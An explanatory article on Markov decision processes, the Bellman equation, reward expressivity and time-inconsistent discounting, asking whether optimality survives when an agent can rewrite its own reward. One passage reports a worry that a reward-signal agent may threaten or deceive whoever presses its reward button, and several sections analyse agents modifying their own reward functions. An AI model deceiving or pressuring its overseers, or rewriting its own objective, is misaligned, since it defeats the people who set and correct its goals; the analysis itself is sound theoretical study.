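# Utility functions over states and actions, and whether the Bellman equation survives when an agent changes its own reward

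## States, actions, rewards and the Bellman equation

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that its actions change. Operations researchers use the model to manage inventories, economists to study saving, and computer scientists to train programs by reward. In each case, a function assigns a number to every action in every situation, and the agent tries to maximize the sum of those numbers over its whole future. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed the theory in the early 1950s, and the equation named after him breaks this problem into choices made one step at a time.

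Normally the reward function is a fixed part of the problem, but some agents may be able to change it. A program with access to its own source code could rewrite the line that defines its goal, and humans could in principle modify the circuitry of their own brains, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Whether the Bellman equation still describes rational choice for such an agent depends on the assumptions behind the equation in the ordinary case.

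### The model

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot's battery is either high or low. At each step the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also go and recharge. Searching collects more cans than waiting but drains the battery. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

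A *state* $s$ describes the situation fully enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what comes next. An *action* $a$ is an option available in that state. The *transition probability* $P(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a real number for taking action $a$ in state $s$ (an average, if chance affects the reward). The *discount factor* $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much future rewards count. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, explained it in terms of money, with a unit of income $n$ days from now worth $\gamma^n$ today. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

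A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. In the widest definition, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, takes as his starting point, a policy may consult the entire history and may randomise. The simplest policies fix one action for each state, and in the standard problem these turn out to be good enough. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards, and the discounted sum of the stream is its *return*:

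$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots$$

A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the rewards are bounded, so is the return.

Returns usually depend partly on chance, so a policy has to be judged by its average return. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ first, even if $\pi$ prescribes a different one, and then follows $\pi$.

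### Three things called utility

People use the word "utility" for at least three of these quantities, which causes few problems until someone proposes to change one of them. Everitt and colleagues give each a separate name. *Instantaneous utility* is the number for a single step, here the reward. They let it depend on everything that has happened so far and keep it between 0 and 1. The *utility of a history* is one number for an entire infinite course of events, which they assume equals the discounted sum of the instantaneous utilities. *Expected utility* is the average of that number over the histories the agent thinks possible, so it is the same as $V$ or $Q$.

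Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether an agent receives a reward of 0.6 at every step forever or a reward of 0 at every step forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The utility of the history is then either 6 or 0. The value before the toss is 3, although no possible history has utility 3.

Valuing a whole history by adding up its rewards is a substantive assumption, and some reasonable-looking preferences over histories fit no reward function. The discounted sum also makes the far future almost irrelevant. Everitt and colleagues show that two histories that agree for the first $n$ steps can differ in utility by at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $n = 50$, this bound is about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 10.

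An agent that "changes its utility function" changes the number assigned to a single step, and its judgement of whole histories may or may not change too. It might keep scoring every later step by the old function, or it might score each step by whatever function it has at that step. These are different agents, even if they start with the same function and the same power to rewrite it.

A utility function also differs from a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, the reward usually arrives from outside as a number. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, notes that anyone can recast such a signal as a utility function that returns the latest number received. She worries that, with a signal, a clever agent may threaten or deceive the person who presses the reward button. A function that refers to the world itself avoids this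 problem, but someone has to write it down in advance. It is also still stored in memory, where an accident, a programmer or the agent itself may overwrite it.

### Splitting the sum

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, started from the problem that finding the best plan by comparing every possible sequence of decisions is impractical. With two actions and fifty steps, there are already more than a thousand trillion sequences. Bellman's solution was that it is enough to have a rule that gives the right decision for whatever state the system is now in.

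The equation behind the rule comes from a small piece of algebra. In the return, take a factor $\gamma$ out of everything after the first term:

$$G = R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\big[\,R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big]$$

The bracket is itself a return, the one the agent would get if it started a step later in state $s_1$. Now average over the states that might come next. For a policy that picks action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$,

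$$V^\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

In the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, the value of a state is the current reward plus the discounted average value of the next state.

To find the best policy Bellman added what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision was, the decisions that remain must themselves form an optimal policy for the state it led to. Write $V^*(s)$ for the most that any policy can earn from $s$. Then

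$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

When the can-collecting robot has a high battery, the maximum is over two actions, waiting and searching. If it waits, it gets the lower reward and is sure to have a high battery next time. If it searches, it gets the higher reward plus an average of $V^*(\text{high})$ and $V^*(\text{low})$, weighted by the probability of each battery level. The equation expresses the loss from a drained battery in the same units as the reward for collecting cans.

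The quantity in the large bracket is $Q^*(s,a)$, and the same equation in terms of $Q^*$ is

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Ma and Stachurski (2018), in *Dynamic Programming Deconstructed*, treat this as one of a family of rearrangements of the Bellman equation. It is convenient for an agent without an accurate description of its world, because an agent that has learned $Q^*$ can choose the best action without knowing any transition probabilities. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where the agent lacks such a description in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

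### Why there is exactly one solution

The Bellman equation determines $V^*$ uniquely if the rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, even though $V^*$ appears on both sides. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Light, 2023) gives a short proof for finite state spaces and, under further conditions, continuous ones.

Let $f$ and $g$ be two guesses at $V^*$, each with one number per state, and let $d$ be the largest gap between them in any state. Put each guess into the right-hand side of the optimality equation and call the results $Tf$ and $Tg$. For any given action the reward $R(s,a)$ appears in both results and cancels. What remains is $\gamma$ times an average of gaps, none of them larger than $d$. So the two results differ by at most $\gamma d$ for every action, and if every entry in one list lies within $\gamma d$ of its counterpart in the other, the largest entries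 do too. Hence

$$\max_s |Tf(s) - Tg(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \,\max_s |f(s) - g(s)|.$$

If $f$ and $g$ were both solutions, the update would leave both unchanged, so the gap $d$ between them would satisfy $d \le \gamma d$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $d$ must be 0, so there is at most one solution. There is at least one because repeated updating from any bounded guess makes smaller and smaller changes and converges to a limit that further updating doesn't change (the general result is the Banach fixed-point theorem).

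The argument fails without discounting. If an agent earns 0.6 at every step in a single state, the equation at $\gamma = 1$ becomes $V = 0.6 + V$, which has no solution. With a reward of zero it becomes $V = V$, and any number solves it. Blackwell found the undiscounted problem substantially harder and approached it as a limit of discounted problems.

### Why the greedy policy is the best one

A policy is *greedy* with respect to $V^*$ if in every state it picks an action that attains the maximum in the optimality equation. Choosing actions this way requires looking only one step ahead, yet no other policy yields more reward in the long run. Light proves this in two parts.

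First, no policy can earn more than the solution of the equation. The largest possible reward divided by $1-\gamma$ is an upper bound on every policy's value. Applying the Bellman update to this bound gives another upper bound, because any policy earns its first reward plus $\gamma$ times what it earns afterwards, and what it earns afterwards is within the original bound. Repeating the update gives a sequence of upper bounds that converges to the unique solution.

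Second, the greedy policy earns that much. Its actions attain the maximum, so the solution of the optimality equation also satisfies the Bellman equation for the greedy policy. The only solution of that equation is the greedy policy's value. Sargent and Stachurski's textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) adds that a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy with respect to $V^*$, and that at least one such policy exists.

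The greedy policy is best from every state, including states the agent will never reach by following it. Grand-Clément compares this with subgame-perfect equilibrium in game theory, where the players' strategies are optimal even at points the game never reaches. An agent that stops after a hundred steps and solves its problem again will therefore arrive at the policy it already has, so it has no reason to restrict its later choices in advance.

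### What the derivation takes for granted

The Bellman equation requires the bracket in the split sum to be the same agent's return one step later, so the $R$ inside the bracket must be the same as the $R$ outside it. Suppose the first action replaces $R$ with another function, and the agent scores each step by the function in force at that step. The bracket then contains the new rewards, so we can't replace it with $V^\pi$, which is defined with the old ones.

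The discount factor must also stay constant. The weights on successive rewards are 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on, and dividing all but the first by $\gamma$ gives the same sequence again. Other weights do not have this property. If an agent weights its first three rewards 1, 0.5 and 0.4, its plan today weights the second and third in the ratio 1 to 0.8, but tomorrow it will weight them 1 to 0.5. An agent whose discounting changes with time has this inconsistency even if its rewards stay the same.

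The optimality equation also makes an assumption about later choices. It values the next state at $V^*(s')$, which is what the *best* policy would earn from there as the present agent counts rewards. That value is correct only if whoever chooses next is trying to maximise the same sum. A commenter on Heinisch's post gave a two-step example that isolates this assumption. An agent sends A or B, then sends A or B again. Between the two steps, an outside program alters the scores in the agent's memory.

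| Messages sent | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

By the usual backward reasoning, the agent should open with A, because the best second choice is then another A, for 10. But the agent will have the new scores when it makes the second choice, so it will send B whatever it sent first. The original function scores that B at −1 after A and at 1 after B, so an agent that cares about the original scores and foresees the change should open with B. It can still reason backwards from the last step, but it has to replace the maximum at the second step with a prediction of what its *successor*, the agent after the change, will do.

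The founders and textbook writers defined away the problem of an agent changing its own reward. Bellman called a policy optimal when it is the most advantageous "according to some preassigned criterion". *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says more explicitly that an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but that the computation defines the task and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

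An obvious repair is to make the reward function part of the state, since a state must include whatever affects the future, and the agent's current reward function does. Choosing a new function is then an ordinary action that changes the state. The contraction argument still holds for any fixed and bounded way of scoring these larger states, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether the old function or the new one should score what the agent does after a change. Writing an equation in the Bellman form is also not enough to guarantee an optimal policy. Ma and Stachurski put the Bellman equation in a very general form, in which almost any rule may combine the present action with the value of what follows, and they need further assumptions to show that a solution leads to an optimal policy.

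### A worker who can change what work pays

A small example lets us compare the possibilities numerically. A worker is always in the same state and either works or idles at each step. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and there are two reward functions, the original $r_0$ and an easier one, $r_1$.

| | Work | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward $r_0$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Easy reward $r_1$ | 0 | 1 |

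The worker starts with $r_0$. With either action, it may also choose which of the two functions it will use from the next step on. This simplifies the model in Everitt and colleagues, where every action combines something done in the world with a choice of utility function for the next step. Neither function rewards or penalizes the switch itself. Everitt and colleagues assume the same, since penalizing every modification would also rule out useful ones, such as a rewrite that makes the agent compute faster without changing its behavior.

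Without the power to modify, the worker has only $r_0$, and the optimality equation is

$$V = \max\{\,0.6 + 0.9V,\;\; 0 + 0.9V\,\}.$$

Working is worth 0.6 more than idling whatever $V$ is, so the worker always works, and $V = 0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. Idling for one step and then returning to work is worth 5.4. Starting from a guess of 0, successive updates give 0.6, 1.14 and 1.626. Each update contracts the distance from the true value by a tenth, from 6 to 5.4, 4.86 and 4.374.

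The figure of 0.6 is arbitrary while there is only one reward function. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The worker without the power to modify would behave the same if the reward for work were 6 or 60. Once there are two functions, the figures matter to any agent that adds rewards from both into one sum, because multiplying $r_0$ by ten and leaving $r_1$ alone changes the comparison between them. They matter much less to an agent that scores everything by $r_0$, which uses $r_1$ only to predict how its successor would behave.

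Everitt and colleagues classify their agents by whose utility function scores the future and whose policy acts in it. The answers fix an equation for the agent's value, and the equation determines what the agent does with its power over its own reward. So for any agent that can change its reward there are four things to ask:

1. Which function scores the steps after a change, the one the agent has now or the one it will have then?
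2. Who does the agent assume will be choosing in those steps, itself as it is now or its successor?
3. What equation does the value satisfy, and is the greedy policy still the best one?
4. Does the best policy leave the reward function alone?

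## A walker on a cliff: preferences that one reward function and one discount factor cannot express

The worker example started with a reward for each action. But an agent may have preferences over whole courses of events, such as preferring one career to another, and expressing these as a fixed reward function of state and action requires further assumptions. If those assumptions fail, there is no fixed reward function to put in the Bellman equation, even if the agent's preferences never change.

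### One number for each history

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms under which numbers can represent preferences over uncertain outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies these axioms to histories, which it defines as finite sequences of observations and actions. The agent compares lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories.

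- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

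An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a function $u$ on histories such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. The zero and unit of $u$ are arbitrary, so a utility of 4.3 has no meaning by itself (Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*).

The theorem does not restrict how $u$ depends on the events inside a history. We can still define rewards from $u$ by setting the reward for an event $t$ after a history $h$ to $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h \cdot t$ is $h$ followed by $t$. If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate terms cancel. But each reward depends on the entire past, so the reward is not yet a function of state and action.

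### Stationarity

Economists had already studied what makes the utility of a future a discounted sum. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, stated postulates for preferences over infinite consumption programs and showed that they imply impatience for broad classes of programs. He never specified which programs the agent compares, and his postulates forced utility to be bounded, which he had not intended. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, fixed these problems and reduced the substantive assumptions to two conditions.

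*Stationarity* requires that if two programs begin with the same consumption, deleting that first item from both and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which program the agent prefers. *Initial-tradeoff independence* requires that the agent's tradeoffs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes later. Together with some technical conditions, these two requirements hold exactly when the agent maximizes $u(x_1) + \rho u(x_2) + \rho^2 u(x_3) + \cdots$ for a constant $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

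Tradeoff independence, with the help of stationarity, lets us write utility as a sum with a separate term for each period, $v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \cdots$. Stationarity then implies that if we delay programs by one period, the terms from the second period on rank them just as the original sum ranked them before the delay. Two such sums that agree on every ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit, so each $v$ is a constant multiple of the one before.

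Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar condition called dynamic consistency. An agent about to take an action prefers one plan for what follows to another if and only if it would still prefer that plan just after acting. Pitis adds two weaker requirements to this condition and the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The agent must be indifferent between plans that differ only in situations that never arise, and what happens far enough in the future must make little difference to it. Every ordinary Markov decision process satisfies all seven axioms, but preferences can satisfy all seven without fitting an ordinary Markov decision process, because none of the axioms corresponds to tradeoff independence.

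### Three paths along a cliff

Pitis's counterexample is a walker who goes along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the walker can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis gives the utilities of seven walks:

| Walk | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
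| From the high path, jump twice in a row, then stay low | 70 |
| From the middle path, jump at once, then stay low | 80 |
| One step along the high path, then jump twice and stay low | 60 |
| One step along the middle path, then jump and stay low | 70 |

These preferences look rational. The low path is the best place to be, but jumping has a downside, and so does delaying the jump. A walker who will never reach the low path would rather be high than in the middle.

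Suppose a single reward function with a discount factor of 0.9 produces these utilities. There are three states, one for each path, and five rewards to find. By the Bellman equation, the utility of a walk is the reward for its first step plus 0.9 times the utility of the rest.

| Action | Equation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | $100 = R + 0.9 \times 100$ | 10 |
| Jump from middle to low | $80 = R + 0.9 \times 100$ | −10 |
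| Jump from high to middle | $70 = R + 0.9 \times 80$ | −2 |
| Stay in the middle | $70 = R + 0.9 \times 80$ | −2 |
| Stay high | $60 = R + 0.9 \times 70$ | −3 |

These rewards also determine the values of the two walks that the equations did not use. Staying high forever earns −3 at every step, which is worth $-3/(1-0.9) = -30$. Staying in the middle forever is worth −20. The walker's utilities for these walks are 50 and 0, so both values are wrong and they rank the walks in the wrong order.

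Changing the discount factor does not help. With discount factor $\gamma$, the reward for each step must be $70 - 80\gamma$ on the middle path and $60 - 70\gamma$ on the high path, which is $10(1-\gamma)$ less. Over an infinite walk, the discounted differences add up to 10, whatever $\gamma$ is. Every such model therefore values the middle path 10 above the high path, while the walker values it 50 below.

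### A discount that depends on state and action

Pitis keeps the axioms and gives up the constant discount. He proves that any preferences satisfying the axioms obey

$$U(s, a\Pi) = \mathcal{R}(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big],$$

where $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following the plan $\Pi$, and $s'$ is the next state. The discount $\Gamma$ is now a function of state and action, just as the reward is.

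The proof starts with a fixed state and action. The agent can rank the plans for what follows either before or after the action, and dynamic consistency makes the two rankings the same. Both rankings cover lotteries, so by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem the earlier utility must equal a constant plus a positive multiplier times the later one. The constant is $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ and the multiplier is $\Gamma(s,a)$. Nothing in the proof forces $\Gamma(s,a)$ to be the same for every state and action.

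Each action now has two unknowns, so finding them requires the utilities of two walks. If the walker takes one step along the high path and then jumps, $60 = \mathcal{R} + 70\,\Gamma$. If it stays high forever, $50 = \mathcal{R} + 50\,\Gamma$. Subtracting gives $\Gamma = 0.5$, and then $\mathcal{R} = 25$. The same method works for the middle path. The seven utilities do not fully determine the values for the other three actions, and Pitis sets the discount for each of them to 0.9.

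| Action | $\mathcal{R}$ | $\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 |

A step along the high path halves the weight of all later rewards, while a step along the middle path reduces it by only an eighth. All seven utilities are now correct. Since no discount in the table exceeds 0.9, the contraction argument for the ordinary Bellman equation also applies here, and the greedy policy is still optimal.

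With these figures the walker satisfies Koopmans's stationarity but violates tradeoff independence, because the best way to spend its first two steps depends on what comes after them. Suppose it starts on the high path and will be on the middle path two steps later. It can stay high for a step and then jump, or jump first and then take a step along the middle. Jumping first is slightly better (61 against 60) if the walker then goes straight on to the low path, but much worse (−2 against 24) if it stays in the middle forever.

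Economists who assume stationarity but not tradeoff independence get recursive preferences, where the value of a future is a function $A(z,v)$ of today's action $z$ and the value $v$ of everything from tomorrow on. *On Aggregators and Dynamic Programming* (Bich, Drugeon and Morhaim, 2015) gives conditions under which the Bellman equation for such a function has exactly one solution. In Pitis's recursion, $A$ is a straight-line function of $v$ for each action.

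The discount can even exceed 1. Suppose the walker tries to stay on the high path but slips to the middle half the time, and after slipping jumps to the low path. With $\mathcal{R} = 25$ and $\Gamma = 1.2$, the value $X$ of trying to stay high satisfies $X = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5X + 0.5 \times 80)$, so $X = 182.5$. A walker who never slipped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of never slipping is zero. Epstein (1983) had derived an almost identical recursion in economics, but capped the discount at 1 because he required utility to be bounded for every conceivable sequence of events. Pitis argues that this requirement is too strict, since an agent has no reason to evaluate sequences that cannot happen.

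An agent that maximizes the constant-discount model's five rewards still behaves optimally, jumping straight down to the low path. Pitis proves that this holds in general. If preferences satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, then for any $\gamma$ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the utility of acting optimally, both from the start and after any first action. The model's values can be wrong only for suboptimal policies.

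Those errors matter once the best policy is no longer available. Suppose a rockfall blocks the way to the low path while the walker is still on the high one. Under the constant-discount rewards, staying high is worth −30 and stepping down to the middle is worth $-2 + 0.9 \times (-20) = -20$, so the walker steps down. By the utilities in the repaired table, it has given up a utility of 50 for one of −2. A walker able to rewrite its own reward could have adopted the simpler constant-discount rewards and behaved the same until the rocks fell. It has no reason to do so, because with $\mathcal{R}$ and $\Gamma$ its later self will rank the options as it does now.

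### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a numerical reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier history. The paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of courses of events. For each kind, it shows that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

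One of their examples has two states and two actions. The designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state, but does not care which action goes with which state. If a reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so the reward function also makes the policies that take the same action in both states optimal. The same kind of problem arises for a robot that should always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction it picks.

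Such tasks are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested each set with a linear program that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

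Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a reward function can make a given policy optimal by assigning +1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. They conclude that expressing a full set of preferences is harder and may require a multiplier on future reward as well as the reward itself.

Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition. To the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms they add a fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with the event $t$ placed in front of every history. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

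$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Placing the same event $t$ before two lotteries $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor $\gamma(t)$, from 0 to 1, that depends only on $t$. (The original axiom is an indifference between two mixtures, so it does not presuppose utilities.) If $B$ is the empty history, with utility 0, and $r(t)$ is the utility of $t$ alone, then $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, which is Pitis's recursion with the discount capped at 1. They give a computer-checked proof that a Markov reward with such a discount represents the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. A constant discount is a further restriction, which the walker's preferences in the cliff example violate.

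The two-state task violates the fifth axiom. The designer prefers action 2 in the second state if the agent took action 1 in the first, and action 1 if it took action 2. Changing the first action therefore reverses the preference over the second, which multiplying by a nonnegative factor cannot do.

Other goals conflict with other axioms. Completeness rules out treating justice and happiness as incomparable, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) observe in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. A limit on average cost can violate independence, since a plan that exceeds the limit by itself may satisfy it when mixed with a lower-cost plan. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for expressing three further classes of task, including those with several objectives and those where the agent cares about risk.

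### Putting the past into the state

Many of these failures disappear if the state records more of the past. Suppose the worker from the running example wants to alternate between working and idling. With a single state, a higher reward for either action makes repeating that action better than alternating, and equal rewards make every policy equally good. If the state records the last action, a reward of 1 for changing activity and 0 for repeating it makes alternating the best policy.

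In the cliff example, the state needs only one extra number, the product of the discounts so far. The reward for each step is this product times $\mathcal{R}$, and the walker adds up its rewards without further discounting. A walker who takes two steps along the high path and then jumps twice receives 25, 12.5, −0.5 and −2.25, then a total of 20.25 on the low path. These add up to 55, the utility that Pitis's table implies for this walk. The reward for the same step is 25 the first time and 12.5 the second, but it is still a fixed function of the larger state.

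At the extreme, the state contains the whole history. The differences $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$ then give a fixed reward function for any preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But the number of possible histories for the worker doubles with every step, so Bellman's method no longer saves computation. An agent also cannot learn the value of a state by returning to it, because no history recurs within a lifetime. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

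Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory sufficient for a finite horizon. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if the agent assigns each plan the same value after either history, and if both conditions still hold after any step added to both histories. Under some regularity conditions, the merged histories can serve as the states of a Bellman equation, and its greedy policy is optimal even among policies that use the full history. How much merging reduces the number of states depends on the preferences. Pitis merges histories in a similar way and notes that this may produce uncountably many states even if the world has only finitely many.

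Haskell's derivation assumes that the agent always agrees with its later self about which plan is better, and enlarging the state cannot make them agree.

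## An agent whose discounting changes with time

An agent can disagree with its later self even if both have the same reward function. Many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days. Thirty days later, they would rather have 100 dollars that day than 110 the next. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this example to introduce *time-inconsistency*, where an agent later prefers to depart from the plan it now thinks best, though it has learned nothing new. The sums have not changed, but both dates are closer, and the weight on each reward depends on how far away it is.

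This problem arises only when an agent must choose between rewards at different times. The worker from the first section never faces that choice while its reward function is fixed, because working gives it a reward immediately and doesn't reduce its later rewards.

### Distance and calendar dates

The first thorough analysis is Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz distinguished weights that depend on a pleasure's calendar date from weights that depend on how far away it is. Champagne next September 26 may matter more to him because that day is his birthday, or less because it is months away. Only the second kind of weight changes as the date approaches. He showed that an agent that discounts by distance will always confirm its earlier plans only if its discount rate is constant. With a constant rate, the relative importance of the years 1957 and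 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957.

Lattimore and Hutter cover both kinds of weight. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

So the agent is consistent exactly when its later weights are a constant multiple of its original ones. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which plan is best. Conversely, if two rewards at different dates are sized so that the agent is indifferent between them at step 1, a consistent agent must still be indifferent at step $k$, so the ratio between their weights must be the same at both steps. If the weights also depend only on how far ahead the reward is, each must be the same fraction of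 the one before, which is Strotz's constant rate.

An agent whose discount weights are tied to fixed dates stays consistent over time, whatever the weights are. An agent that ignores everything after step 100 is therefore consistent, but one that always looks two steps ahead is not. The weights 1, 0.5 and 0.4 from the first section make an agent inconsistent only if it restarts them at every step. If they are fixed to steps 0, 1 and 2, the agent at step 1 still weighs the last two rewards 0.5 to 0.4, as it planned. The Bellman equation then holds if the state includes the date and the discount at step $t$ is $d_{t+1}/d_t$, where $d_t$ is the weight on step $t$. Pitis allows discounts that vary in this way.

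### Six units now or ten later

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a common model of present bias, gives the rewards from now on the weights $1, \beta\gamma, \beta\gamma^2, \dots$ (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024, *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*). A $\beta$ below 1 reduces the weight of every later reward relative to the present one. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. Suppose an agent with these weights can have either 6 units of reward at step 1 or 10 units at step 2.

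| Viewpoint | 6 at step 1 | 10 at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 | 0.405 × 10 = 4.05 |
| Step 1 | 6 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 |

At step 0 the agent plans to wait for the 10, but at step 1 it takes the 6. Taking the 6 is worth 1.35 less than waiting under its step-0 weights, so at step 0 it would give up as much as 1.35 units of immediate reward to make its later self wait.

Several changes would achieve this. The agent could remove the option of taking the 6, or impose a penalty of more than 1.5 for taking it, which it would never incur. It could rewrite its reward function so that the early option gives 4 instead of 6, which would make its later self prefer to wait. It could also remove its present bias from step 1 on, so that its later self compares 6 with 9. Unlike the cliff walker in the previous section, an agent of this kind therefore has a reason to modify itself, and perhaps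 its reward function, even though it judges every outcome by its current reward function.

Lattimore and Hutter's condition also implies that the agent would choose a successor that keeps today's relative weights for the remaining steps. Seen from step 0, the weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.45, 0.405 and 0.3645, each 0.9 times the one before, so the successor would have a constant discount factor of 0.9 and no present bias. It would be time-consistent, so its discounting would give it no reason to modify itself again.

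People also pay to bind themselves. Strotz's examples include Christmas Clubs (savings plans whose low returns are otherwise hard to justify) and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he gave up interest by doing so. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Someone who is unsure of them will also pay to keep options open.

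### Naive, committed and sophisticated agents

Now suppose the agent can also take 3 units at step 0, which ends the problem. At step 0, it values waiting for the 10 at 4.05, taking the 3 at 3, and taking the 6 at 2.7.

The economist Peter Hammond gave an example with the same structure in 1976, which Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and would rather abstain than become an addict. But once addicted, they will prefer to continue. Hammond saw the reversal of preference as the essential feature, whatever causes it. Here the person's own first action causes it, so taking the drug is a form of self-modification.

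Strotz described three ways of responding to such a reversal. A *naive* agent does not foresee it, a *committed* agent binds itself in advance, and a *sophisticated* agent foresees it but cannot bind itself. If commitment is free, they do the following:

| Agent | What it does | Value by step-0 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the 3, then takes the 6 | 2.7 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 3 | 3 |
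| Committed | Declines the 3 and binds itself to wait for the 10 | 4.05 |

Each agent solves a different problem. Let $J_t(\pi)$ be the expected return that the agent at step $t$, using its weights at that step, assigns to following policy $\pi$ from then on. The committed agent maximizes $J_0(\pi)$ once and follows the result. The naive agent maximizes $J_t(\pi)$ at every step, takes the first action of the best policy, and then does the same again with new weights. The sophisticated agent needs a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies

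$$\hat\pi_t \in \arg\max_a\; J_t(a, \hat\pi_{t+1}, \hat\pi_{t+2}, \dots) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

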